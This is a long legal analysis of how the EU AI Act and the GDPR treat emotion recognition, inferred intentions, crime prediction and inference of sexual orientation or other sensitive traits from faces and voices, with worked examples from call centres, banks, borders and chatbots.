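The ban also covers education broadly, including public and private institutions, online courses, vocational schools, continuing training and admission tests, for students of any age. It doesn't apply to an adult who chooses to use a language app with emotion recognition, but a school that requires students to use the same app breaks it. During an online exam, a university may track where students look to detect cheating, but may not use the same cameras to infer who is anxious.

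The Commission's guidance also permits some training uses. A call centre may give an employee emotion recognition software for personal training if the results don't reach the human resources department or affect the employee's assessment or promotion. Schools may use it in role-play for trainee actors or teachers if it can't influence their grades. The article itself has exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, so an employer who uses the software for training is relying on guidance that doesn't bind a court.

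### Medical and safety exceptions

The Commission interprets both written exceptions narrowly. It limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Using AI for general wellbeing or to monitor stress, motivation or job satisfaction doesn't qualify.

Burnout detection is banned even if the employer only wants to help. An employer who learns that someone is close to burning out might reduce their workload, or might quietly stop considering them for promotion, and employees are badly placed to object to the monitoring. Employers can still ask people how they are or run a survey.

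The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not property, so a warehouse can't screen its staff for nervousness to catch thieves. Measuring boredom is normally banned too, but the Commission would allow it where a lapse in concentration poses a specific danger, such as when staff work with dangerous machines or chemicals. The employer could not use the same data to assess performance.

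Even a use that qualifies must be strictly necessary to meet a medical or safety need, and business convenience doesn't count. The Commission expects limits on the monitoring's duration, its scale and the number of people it covers, and suggests getting a written expert opinion beforehand. Employers must also consider whether something less intrusive would work.

The Commission accepts emotion recognition that assists employees or students with autism, or improves accessibility for people who are blind or deaf, and it mentions helping them understand the emotions of colleagues. This use fits the limits above less easily, because the software then analyses the faces of colleagues who have no medical reason for it. It is also unclear whether such an aid must be a CE-marked medical device, or whether that requirement applies only to treatment.

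Member states can go further than the Act in protecting workers. The Commission gives the example of a national law that bans emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

### Two voices on the same call

Whether the Act bans emotion inference can depend on whose emotions the software infers. In a call centre, the Act bans voice analysis that detects an employee's anger but not a customer's, even if the software is the same. Analysing customers' voices might help employees cope with difficult callers.

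The ban is about people's dependence on their employer for a salary, and a call centre's customers don't have that dependence. Customers are still not always in a much stronger position than employees, since someone whose bank account is frozen can't easily hang up and call a different bank. If a company used customers' emotions to manipulate them or to exploit a vulnerability such as age or disability, and significant harm was likely, two other bans in Article 5 could apply.

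A call centre tool that analyses customers' voices may also analyse the employee's. Similarly, a system used to detect aggressive spectators, for example in a football stadium, may also analyse the security staff. The European Commission puts such systems outside the ban because employees are not their main target, but it expects the deployer to take precautions and make sure employees are not harmed as a result. A call centre could presumably make the same argument, as long as employees' emotion scores were not used in their appraisals.

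An employer might use software to rank its employees by how angry their customers sound. This would affect employees' careers without inferring their emotions, so the ban on emotion inference at work would not seem to apply. But the high-risk category for AI that evaluates workers probably would.

### High-risk emotion recognition

Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban is normally high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. That includes customer analysis, as well as medical and safety uses at work. The most detailed official guide to this category is the European Commission's draft from May 2026, which gives these examples of systems that count:

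- Police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" from someone's gait, movement and face.
- Games software that tracks players' faces and posture to measure excitement or frustration, so that the developer can improve the game.
- Call-centre software that analyses the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices, even if it only produces satisfaction statistics.
- A smart watch that uses heart rate or voice to tell its wearer that they are sad or bored.

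The Commission adds that it doesn't matter whether the call-centre system can identify the customer, or whether the watch shows its results to anyone other than the wearer. The drowsiness alarm and the smile counter are the examples of systems outside the category.

The draft also mentions AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. A companion may be high-risk if its provider intends it to recognise emotions from voice or video calls, but being a companion is not enough to make it high-risk. A companion that infers from typed messages that its user is lonely falls outside point 1(c), however personal those messages are.

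Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it meets one of several conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. But the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, which software that evaluates an individual's emotions usually does. In July 2026 the Commission wrote that all emotion recognition systems are high-risk unless the Act bans them, without mentioning the exception.

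That statement comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). They refer readers to the guidelines on high-risk classification for a detailed explanation of what an emotion recognition system is, "including the practical examples". However, the high-risk guidelines still appear to be a draft.

The Commission was due to publish its guidelines on high-risk AI by 2 February 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, an article by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. It released the draft only in May. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of the year (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026), but none seems to have appeared by early December.

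A companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), confirms that the Commission planned to collect more feedback before adopting the guidelines. Even the final version won't be binding. Companies that have had to notify people since August therefore have to decide whether their product is an emotion recognition system while the Commission could still change the examples meant to help them.

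### The duty to tell people

Article 50(3) requires deployers to inform people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them. The duty covers everyone exposed to the system, including children, whether the analysis happens live or later from a recording. Deployers must give the notice by the time of the first exposure, and it must be clear and meet the needs of people with disabilities. The Commission accepts written, spoken or visual notices. Its example is a message shown before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their face and captures their emotions.

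The AI Act requires a call centre to tell callers that it is analysing their emotions, but not why, what it concluded or what it will do with the result. Data-protection law may require the call centre to explain more. Article 50(3) doesn't give callers a right to refuse the analysis. Giving notice also doesn't make an unlawful system lawful, so an employer can't avoid the ban by telling staff about the system.

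Police and other authorities are exempt from the duty to give notice where the law permits them to use emotion recognition to detect, prevent or investigate crimes, subject to safeguards. Most other exceptions in Article 50 require a law that explicitly authorises the undisclosed use, but for this one it is enough that the general rules on police powers permit it. An officer whose body camera flags an aggressive posture may therefore not have to tell the person being filmed.

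The notice duty also falls only on deployers, and someone who uses a product for purely personal reasons isn't one. If a person buys the smart watch and wears it at home, it's unclear who owes the notice. The manufacturer might count as a deployer if it runs the analysis as a continuing service under its own authority. If it only sold the watch, the wearer would have to rely on data-protection law and the provider's high-risk duties, which don't apply yet.

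### What applies when

The ban took effect first, then the notice requirement, and the high-risk duties will apply last. For now, a company that uses emotion recognition on customers must tell them so, but the system doesn't yet have to meet the Act's high-risk standards. The table follows the Commission's reading, which limits all of these rules to biometric data.

| Use | Rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|
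| On employees, applicants or students, without a medical or safety reason | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| On employees, applicants or students, for a qualifying medical or safety reason | Notice | 2 August 2026 |
| | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| On customers, players, audiences and others | Notice | 2 August 2026 |
| | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| From the meaning of text alone, in any setting | No emotion-specific rule in the Act | – |

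The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them in the July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), because technical standards were late and member states were slow to prepare, they said. The standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service. The amendment did not change the August 2026 date for notices, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

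### Fines and enforcement

The fines of €35 million or 7% of turnover for breaking the ban are maximums, as Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses, and the actual amount depends on the case. The maximum for failing to give the notice is €15 million or 3%, the same maximum that Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives for companies that don't mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. The Act's penalties chapter took effect on 2 August 2025, so the ban carried no penalties under the Act for its first six months.

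No fine under the emotion ban seems to have become public by early December 2026, but inspections have begun. In September, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first round of inspections for banned AI practices. The inspections included the telemarketing industry, where AI can analyse the voices of both employees and customers during calls.

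In Denmark, the digital agency supervises the ban on inferring emotions, while the data protection authority supervises the ban on inferring traits such as sexual orientation from biometric data, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's main guidance on the bans, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. A company that inferred both from the same face would answer to both regulators. When the notice duty began in August, the newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor for the new rules. Callers who were not told that software was rating their anger therefore had no clear place in Denmark to complain, even though they had a right to be told.

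## Intent: deception, predicted crime and what a user is trying to do

The AI Act's workplace ban covers software that analyses a worker's voice and labels them angry. It is much less clear whether the ban covers software that labels the same worker "about to resign", because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers "emotions or intentions", but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions.

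### Does the workplace ban cover intentions?

The European Commission thinks the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions also covers intentions. In paragraph 245 of its 2025 guidelines, it says the ban should cover identifying emotions as well as inferring them, because inferring something generally involves identifying it. It adds intentions in the same sentence without giving a separate reason. The Dutch data protection authority also includes intentions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The Forum, a privacy think tank, argues that intentions seem to fall outside the ban because neither the ban nor Recital 44 mentions them. But it also lists intentions that could fall within the ban, such as planning to drop out of school.

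The Forum is wrong about the recital, which warns that systems inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data may discriminate. But the recital's call for a ban covers only systems that detect people's "emotional state", and the article names only emotions, so the Forum's conclusion still fits the text better. The Commission adds intentions to the ban and limits it to biometric data so that it matches the Act's other emotion rules. The limit spares some employers a fine, but adding intentions exposes employers to fines for something the article doesn't name. EU law requires penalties to be foreseeable, so a court may be reluctant to accept that addition.

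The best argument for the Commission's position is the purpose of the ban. An employer who believes a worker is about to quit may pass them over for promotion or dismiss them first, which is probably worse for the worker than being thought annoyed. But even if the ban didn't cover intentions, workers would keep some protection, because inferring an intention from a face or voice would still meet the definition of emotion recognition. The rules on notice would therefore apply, and later so would those on high-risk systems.

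The dispute won't matter for many products, because they infer intention from emotion. One of the Commission's examples is a system that infers from voice or gestures that a student is furious and about to become violent. Inferring the fury is enough to trigger the ban. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also treat a police body camera meant to predict fights as emotion recognition, because it infers anger. Neither example shows what would count as an intention without an emotion.

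The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that detects from an employee's face during video calls that they intend to resign. A vendor could train such a model on recordings of meetings, labelled only with who left in the following year. The model might never output an emotion. The vendor could even argue that it predicts resignations without inferring intentions. If people in a certain job usually leave after two years, for example, the model can correctly predict a resignation that the employee hasn't thought about yet.

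### Lie detectors

Lying involves an intention to deceive, so on a literal reading every lie detector that works from a face or a voice might be an emotion recognition system. But the Act lists "polygraphs or similar tools" separately, as high-risk when police or migration, asylum and border authorities use them, or when others do so on their behalf. That listing doesn't authorise the use of a lie detector, which must also be lawful under other EU and national rules.

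A traditional polygraph measures heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and how well the skin conducts electricity. The Commission's draft adds voice stress analysis, eye tracking, brain imaging and software that interprets brief facial movements. It distinguishes all of these from emotion recognition because their purpose is to detect deception rather than sadness or anger. But it accepts that a lie detector that looks for fear as a sign of lying may also count as emotion recognition. When this brings a border system under the biometric part of the high-risk list as well, the draft requires an outside body to assess it. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products as detecting lies without mentioning fear.

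Lawmakers once treated polygraphs and tools for detecting a person's emotional state more alike. A draft of the Act put both in the high-risk entries for policing and migration, according to Hupont and Gómez (2022) in *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language*.

The Commission also classifies software as high-risk if police use it to judge a witness's credibility from the consistency of their statements, even if it measures nothing about the body. It falls under a separate entry on the reliability of evidence. Analysis of a transcript is therefore regulated more closely in a police investigation than in a job interview, where the emotion rules don't cover it.

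The polygraph entries don't cover employers or insurers. Suppose the employer in the phone interview bought software marketed as able to detect lies from applicants' voices. If the workplace ban covers intentions, it should cover this software, because lying involves an intention to deceive. If the ban covers only emotions, the answer could depend on whether the software detects lies by detecting fear. Either way, the Act's high-risk category for recruitment would probably apply.

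The Commission's examples for border control include a system that gives guards a "credibility indicator" while they interview a traveller, and one that analyses voices in visa interviews. Both are high-risk even though an officer makes the decision, because officers may rely too heavily on the score.

The EU funded research on a system like this in the iBorderCtrl project, which ran from 2016 to 2019. An on-screen avatar questioned travellers while software analysed their faces for signs of lying. The project tested the system with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the EU agency that managed the funding, seeking documents about the project, including assessments of its ethics and legality. In 2021 the EU's General Court partly ruled in Breyer's favour, but let the agency withhold material to protect the project partners' commercial interests.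 The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in September 2023. The case was about access to documents, so neither court decided whether lie detection at borders is lawful. Under the AI Act, a finished version of the system would be high-risk, not banned.

### Predicting crime

The ban in Article 5(1)(d) covers AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Unlike the emotion rules, it doesn't require biometric data, so it can apply to a prediction from text, spending records or a home address. It also doesn't require an inference about intent, so a system can break the ban by giving someone a high risk score for a burglary they have never considered.

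The Commission explains the ban's aim by citing Recital 42, under which authorities should judge people on what they have actually done. The recital's examples of traits and characteristics include nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car, few of which most people would call personality traits. The Commission's examples of systems that are likely to be illegal include one that scores children's risk of future violence, partly using the risk scores of their siblings and friends.

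The ban covers predictions based "solely" on profiling. Police can't escape it by adding a token fact to a profile, because the Commission expects any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The article also exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. For example, if two people have discussed buying weapons in dark-web chat groups, police investigating a possible armed robbery may use AI to combine their cars' movements with predictions of where crime is likely. The ban doesn't cover predictions about places alone, or about minor administrative offences.

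Police software that profiles people or scores their risk of offending is generally high-risk if it isn't banned. The Commission's draft includes in this category a system that monitors online posts and flags users as potential extremists based on the sentiment of their posts, their posting patterns and their contacts. The draft explains why this isn't illegal social scoring, but not why it isn't crime prediction based solely on profiling. The reason is probably that holding extremist views isn't in itself an offence, although police presumably look for people with these views because they expect some of them to commit offences.

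The draft also covers intentions that aren't necessarily criminal. In one example, a system uses a traveller's recent online searches to infer how likely they are to migrate irregularly, and flags them for border guards. This is high-risk, and the Act would ban it only if it amounted to social scoring or prohibited crime prediction. The Act covers this inference because of the setting and the authority using it, even though the input is text.

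### The customer who may be about to rob a bank

The Commission's view is that supermarkets and banks can use cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery without breaking the workplace emotion ban, as long as they don't track employees and have sufficient safeguards. The ban doesn't cover this use because customers aren't workers. The Commission doesn't say with this example whether the ban on crime prediction also applies.

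The Commission applies that ban to the police and to companies that the law entrusts with police tasks, that make predictions at the request of the police, or that have a legal duty to assess the risk of specific crimes. It doesn't apply the ban to a company that assesses customers in the ordinary course of business to protect its own interests, where any link to crime is "purely accidental and secondary". A bank that tries to prevent a robbery is protecting its own interests, but the camera's whole purpose is to predict a crime, so the link is hard to call accidental.

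A bank has a better defence if its camera responds to what customers do rather than to whether they look nervous. The Commission exempts systems that detect suspicious, dangerous behaviour in a crowd, provided that a person meaningfully reviews the result. A guard can check whether a customer put on a mask at the door, but a nervous look may have an innocent cause, such as waiting for a decision on a loan.

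The Commission is more cautious about border tools, warning that those inferring "criminal intent" from someone's gaze or speech patterns may fall within the crime prediction ban. A nervous glance seems no better as evidence in a bank than at passport control. Even if the bank's camera is legal, it probably counts as high-risk emotion recognition, because it infers an intention from biometric data.

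### What a chatbot concludes about its user

General-purpose models have to estimate what users want to answer them. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and many run separate classifiers that screen conversations for misuse. This screening often involves inferring intent, since the same words can have an innocent or a harmful purpose. Someone who asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed may want to clean safely or to hurt someone.

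Suppose a man types, "How can I read my wife's messages without her knowing?" A model could infer the goal of his request (he wants spying software), his future conduct (he will secretly install it on her phone) or his character (he is controlling). Different rules could apply to each inference.

No rule in the AI Act specifically covers inferring the goal of a typed request. But read literally, the Act's definition of emotion recognition might cover a voice assistant that works out that its user wants to set a timer, because it infers an intention from a voice. Lawmakers can hardly have meant this, and the sensible reading treats the meaning of spoken words like a transcript, which isn't biometric data. An assistant that concluded from a caller's hesitant tone that they were about to cancel a subscription would be much closer to the definition, if that was part of its purpose.

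Predicting the man's conduct could fall under the ban on crime prediction, because secretly reading a spouse's messages is a crime in many countries. The company can refuse his request without such a prediction, for example by using a filter that blocks every message of this kind without assessing the sender. Giving his account a risk score comes closer to what the ban covers, although the Commission's exemption for ordinary business would probably protect a company that only wanted to prevent misuse of its product. The company's legal position would be much weaker if it combined harmless messages with a user's age and nationality to label them a likely criminal, especially if the police had asked for the label.

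The crime prediction ban applies to a judgment of character only if someone uses it to predict an offence. The ban on social scoring could also apply if the company evaluated the man's behaviour or personality over time and then treated him badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what he had done. The company could fairly easily justify closing his account after he repeatedly tried to get spyware, but it would find it harder to justify telling a landlord that it had labelled him "controlling".

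Companies may also have to look for some intentions, since separate laws require certain chatbots to detect signs that a user is suicidal.

### Intent in data-protection law

Neither the GDPR nor the LGPD gives intent any special status. If a company stores the label "planning fraud" with a user's account, the label is personal data, but it isn't sensitive merely because it describes an intention. A label can be sensitive if the intention concerns a sensitive subject, such as health (an intention to have an abortion) or union membership (an intention to join a union).

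The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting someone's behaviour or reliability, so it easily covers predictions of conduct and many judgments of character. It fits less well when a model guesses what a single question means, because the model is interpreting a sentence more than evaluating a person.

Data about predicted crimes may get extra protection in the EU. Article 10 of the GDPR allows organisations to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where the law authorises it. It's unclear whether this covers an offence that a model predicts but nobody has committed. Brazil's list of sensitive data doesn't include criminal records or predictions of crime.

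A separate EU directive governs how police use personal data and forbids profiling that leads to discrimination. Brazil's LGPD leaves data processing exclusively for public security or criminal investigation to separate legislation, so most of its rules wouldn't apply to a Brazilian police force that used AI to predict who will commit a crime.

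## Sexual orientation and beliefs read from faces and voices

In the hiring case, the AI Act deals more clearly with the label "probably gay" than with "about to quit". Article 5(1)(g) bans software that infers that label from the recording of the applicant's voice, and the same ban would apply to a bank, a landlord or a nightclub. It doesn't apply if the software infers the label from the transcript, so the applicant then has to rely on data-protection and discrimination law.

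### Five conditions

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission divides the ban into five conditions and requires all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so from their biometric data.
5. Its aim is to work out their sexual orientation, sex life, race, political opinions, union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs.

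Article 3(40) of the AI Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one whose purpose is to sort people into specific categories using their biometric data. The definition excludes some ancillary features. *Recital 16*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, lists hair colour, age, tattoos, language, religion, sexual orientation and "behavioural or personality traits", among other categories.

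The mention of personality is relevant to the label "emotionally unstable", which may describe a temperament rather than an emotion. Software that infers it from a voice is arguably sorting people by personality. Personality isn't on the ban's list of traits, so Article 5(1)(g) wouldn't stop the employer from using the system, but the employer would have to tell applicants about it. In guidelines from July 2026, the European Commission applies the notice duty to every biometric categorisation system that the Act doesn't ban, whether or not it is high-risk.

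The ban applies only to systems that categorise people individually, so it doesn't cover a system that assesses a whole group without looking at its members. A camera that guesses each visitor's orientation and keeps only the totals probably still categorises people individually, because the Commission gives software that counts demographics from faces and height as an example of individual categorisation. The Future of Privacy Forum contradicts the Commission by presenting the same kind of software as group analysis that the ban doesn't cover.

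### A closed list of traits

The list in Article 5(1)(g) is shorter than the GDPR's list of special categories. The European Commission's draft on high-risk AI puts the traits that are only on the GDPR's list, mainly health, genetic data and ethnic origin, in the high-risk tier. Age and gender are on neither list. The table applies the Commission's examples, some of which come from that draft and could still change.

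| What the system does | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Sorts social-media users by assumed orientation, using faces in their photographs | Banned |
| Claims to deduce race from a voice | Banned |
| Claims to deduce religion from faces or tattoos | Banned |
| Infers early signs of disease from how patients walk | High-risk, with notice |
| Infers airport passengers' ethnic origin from face or gait | High-risk, with notice |
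| Guesses a customer's gender from typing rhythm | Notice only |
| Shows a shopper how a product would look on their face | Usually outside the definition |
| Sorts people by scarves, crosses or social-media activity | Outside the definition |

Race and ethnic origin will be hard to distinguish in practice. The Act bans cameras that sort passengers by "race" but allows, under conditions, cameras that sort them by "ethnic origin", even though the two products could be much the same. The list also names sexual orientation but not gender identity, so it isn't clear that the ban covers a system said to identify transgender people by their faces.

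The Commission also says the ban doesn't cover sorting people by skin colour. A nightclub could install a door camera that flags dark-skinned customers and insist that it never infers anyone's race. Discrimination law would still forbid the club from turning those customers away. The Future of Privacy Forum raises the general problem that systems can avoid naming a sensitive trait and still produce similar outcomes, and the guidelines don't resolve it.

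### Tattoos, necklaces and posts

Software counts as biometric categorisation only if it uses a person's body or movements. Software that labels someone a Christian because they wear a cross necklace falls outside the definition, since a necklace is an accessory. A tattoo of the same cross is on the skin, and the Commission treats software that infers religion from it as banned. The two inferences are about equally reliable, and either could lead to someone losing a job.

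The exclusion for social-media activity matters more in practice. A platform can learn a good deal about which users are gay from the accounts they follow and the posts they like, and it breaks this ban only if it analyses their faces or voices. Data-protection law may restrict both methods.

### Features that a service can't do without

Article 3(40) excludes categorisation that is "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". The exclusion covers a shop's website that previews glasses on a customer, because the site has to work out the shape of the customer's face and nobody would use that function without the shop. It also covers filters that let people alter their pictures on a social network. Under Recital 16, the exclusion does not apply if a company adds a feature to another service to get around the Act.

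A system escapes the ban only if it is both ancillary to another service and technically necessary. The European Commission accepts that sorting users by political orientation from their photographs may be ancillary to selling political adverts. But a platform can show adverts without sorting users this way, so the sorting isn't technically necessary and the ban applies. The Commission reaches the same result for adverts aimed at users by their assumed sexual orientation. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats the sexual orientation example in *Prohibited practices*.

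### Labelling a dataset

The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets". Developers need to do this to find out who is missing from their data. For example, if a recruitment tool was trained on recordings in which one ethnic group did worse, its developer may have to label the recordings by group to find and correct the bias. The exemption also covers the police. *Recital 30 AI systems for biometric categorisation*, on ai-act-law.eu, reproduces the recital behind the exemption, which mentions sorting images by hair or eye colour. The Commission adds the example of sorting suspected child abuse images by features such as scars, to help identify victims.

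This exemption has to be limited to work on the dataset itself. Otherwise a platform could call its users' photographs a dataset, label each one "gay" or "straight" and sell adverts based on those labels, which the ban forbids.

The July 2026 amendment also allows companies to process sensitive data in more cases to look for bias. Under the new Article 4a, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, providers and deployers of most AI systems may do so if it is strictly necessary, synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work, and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. That could justify asking volunteers for their orientation to test a system for bias. It is a weak basis for guessing orientation from faces, because the guesses would be too unreliable to test anything against.

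### Why the ban applies everywhere

Unlike the emotion ban, the ban on inferring sensitive traits in Article 5(1)(g) isn't limited to work and education, and it has no medical or safety exceptions. The Commission doesn't compare the two bans directly, but it gives different reasons for them. It ties the emotion ban to unequal power at work and in education, and accepts that emotion recognition can be useful in medicine and safety. The reasons it gives for the Article 5(1)(g) ban are human dignity and discrimination, and its example is a person refused a service because a system considers them to be of a certain race. A shop or landlord can do that to someone they don't employ.

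There are other reasons to treat inferring sexual orientation differently from inferring emotion. A label of "gay" can stay on file for years, while a customer's anger soon passes, and in some families and countries the label puts people in danger whether or not it is true. It is also hard to think of a good reason to guess someone's orientation from their face, since anyone with a legitimate need to know can usually ask. The evidence for reading emotions from faces is weak in every setting, including those where the Act allows it, so the science doesn't explain the difference in treatment.

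Consent doesn't lift this ban either. A dating app that offered to "verify" its members' orientation from a selfie would break it even if every member agreed. But the GDPR lets people give explicit consent to the processing of sensitive data. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the Future of Privacy Forum gives the GDPR priority and sees a possible conflict between the two. The Commission holds that the ban narrows what companies may lawfully do with personal data. The Commission has the better argument, because consent lifts only the GDPR's own prohibition and doesn't entitle a company to process the data when another law forbids it.

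### Can software tell who is gay?

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University published the best-known attempt to infer sexual orientation from faces in 2018. They took 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white Americans from a dating site and inferred each person's orientation from the sex of the partners they were looking for. They used an existing face-recognition network to turn each face into a list of numbers, then trained a simple statistical model to predict orientation from those numbers.

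The model identified the gay man 81% of the time when given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, compared with 61% for human judges. Its accuracy rose to 91% with five photographs of each man. It was less accurate with women.

Those percentages describe a choice between two men, one of whom is known to be gay. Guessing about a single man is harder, because most men are straight. Wang and Kosinski simulated this with 1,000 men, of whom 70 were gay, using five photographs of each. Of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay, 47 were. That is far better than chance, but labelling all 100 as gay would have been wrong about 53 straight men and missed 23 gay ones.

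Wang and Kosinski argued that the result fitted a theory that prenatal hormones influence both orientation and face shape. The same year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell offered a more ordinary explanation based on how people present and photograph themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed in how often they wore glasses, makeup and facial hair. A few yes-or-no questions about such habits predicted orientation nearly as well as the model had from one photograph. They also suggested that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below, which makes the jaw look larger, and straight women from above.

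John Leuner tested both accounts in 2019, using 20,910 new photographs from dating sites. The basic finding held up, with 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women. Leuner found no link between head position and orientation, so camera angle did not explain the result. But a model trained on heavily blurred faces scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Blurring removes most facial detail and leaves brightness and colour, so much of the signal probably came from how people present and photograph themselves.

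In 2021 Kosinski reported that a similar method could also tell the liberal from the conservative in 72% of pairs, using profile pictures of more than a million people. In 2024 Kosinski and colleagues photographed 591 people under controlled conditions, with neutral expressions, no makeup and identical black T-shirts. After they accounted for age, gender and ethnicity, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's views was .22. At that level, the model would correctly identify the more conservative of two people about 57% of the time.

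All of these were classifiers trained for one task. Their scores are a poor guide to how well a chatbot that accepts images would do, since its developer has usually not trained it to infer people's orientation.

Whether a system works makes little difference to the ban, because the European Commission's guidelines describe banned systems as ones that a vendor "claims to be capable" of deducing race or religion. As with the emotion ban, a product that doesn't work can still be illegal, and proving that it works is no defence. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a European university could repeat the 2018 study without breaking this ban, though it would still have to comply with data-protection law.

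Vendors could, however, use the criticism of the research to claim that software responding to glasses and lighting doesn't use biometric data. Glasses are an accessory, a beard is part of the body, and makeup is somewhere in between. An authority could answer that the product takes faces as input and that the vendor sells it as a way to read them.

### A man in a photograph

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a man to a chatbot and asks whether he is gay. The chatbot replies, "Probably, yes."

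The company meets the first condition because it has placed the chatbot on the EU market. The user has no duties under the Act if the question is purely personal. A landlord who asks about a prospective tenant is acting professionally and counts as a deployer. A blackmailer could also count as one, because the Commission doesn't regard criminal activity as purely personal, even when it makes no money.

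The chatbot has categorised one particular man by his sexual orientation, which is on the list. The reply "Probably straight" would also count, because it is a conclusion about his orientation, but "I can't tell that from a photograph" would not.

Whether the chatbot used biometric data is harder to settle, because the Act requires "specific technical processing" of a person's characteristics. A chatbot typically converts the whole picture into numbers, including the wallpaper, so its provider could argue that the processing isn't specific to the man's face. The provider could also argue that the data must be able to identify someone, because the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 14* says biometric data should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition, which includes that requirement. But the same recital lists categorising people and recognising their emotions as uses of biometric data,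 alongside identifying them. Requiring identification would also exclude many of the systems that the Act's emotion rules plainly target. A court would probably reject both arguments.

A chatbot that infers the sexual orientation of a man in a photo categorises him biometrically only if it bases the answer on his face or body. An answer based on a rainbow wristband or a caption about his husband doesn't count. The chatbot's own explanation can't settle which cue it used. A better test is to cover the man's face and body and ask again, then show the face alone. If the chatbot gives the same answer only when it can see the face, it probably used the face.

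The remaining requirement in the definition is that the system be "for the purpose of" assigning people to categories. A chatbot advertised as able to spot gay men would meet it, but most companies don't advertise this, and some instruct their chatbots to refuse such requests. The foreseeability test that lawmakers adopted in July 2026 for intimate images doesn't apply to this ban, so it isn't enough that the company could have predicted that someone would ask. The landlord clearly has that purpose, but the definition refers to the system's purpose.

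## When an inference becomes special-category data under the GDPR

A landlord who asks a chatbot whether a prospective tenant is gay may escape the AI Act's ban because nobody built the chatbot to answer that question. The GDPR covers the answer whatever the chatbot was built for, and whether it worked from a face, a voice or a sentence in a transcript. The answer gets extra protection if it falls within the "special categories" of personal data in Article 9. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted those categories broadly enough to include many inferences. A draft Commission proposal leaked in 2025 would have undone much of that case law.

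### What is on the list

Article 9(1) bans the processing of personal data in these categories:

- health
- sex life and sexual orientation
- race and ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religion and philosophical beliefs
- membership of a trade union
- genetic data
- biometric data, if the purpose is to identify a person uniquely

The prohibition has ten exceptions, including explicit consent, medical care and data that people have clearly made public themselves. A company can often use ordinary personal data on the basis of its "legitimate interests", if it weighs them against the person's own, but that isn't enough for data on the list. Most businesses need explicit consent instead, and an employer can rarely rely on it because an applicant who wants the job isn't really free to refuse.

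Emotion, intent and personality are not on the GDPR's list of special categories, and regulators can't add them through guidance. "Angry", "about to quit" and "introverted" are therefore ordinary personal data unless they also reveal something on the list, most commonly health. The GDPR's definition of health data includes mental health, so a label such as "depressed" usually qualifies, while "sad" doesn't. The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on the labels below, but the definitions suggest these answers.

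| Inference | Special-category data? |
|---|---|
| Angry about a late parcel | No |
| Angry about a new abortion law | Probably, as a political opinion or philosophical belief |
| Introverted | No |
| Showing signs of depression | Yes, as health data |
| Planning to change jobs | No |
| Planning to convert to Islam | Yes, as a religious belief |

It is hard to say whether the label in the hiring case, "emotionally unstable", is health data. A vendor would call it a personality score, on a scale that covers everyone. But the tenth edition of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases lists "emotionally unstable personality disorder" as a diagnosis, and a manager who reads the label in an applicant's file could easily take it as a comment on their mental health. The applicant would have a stronger case if the vendor had set its cut-off using patients with that diagnosis.

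### Why a mood scan usually isn't biometric data here

Software that scans a face for mood usually produces no biometric data under the GDPR, because a result such as "72% happy" could describe millions of people and so can't identify anyone. Some software first makes a map of the face detailed enough to identify someone, but Article 9 covers that map only if the purpose is to identify people. A shop measuring the average mood at its tills doesn't have that purpose.

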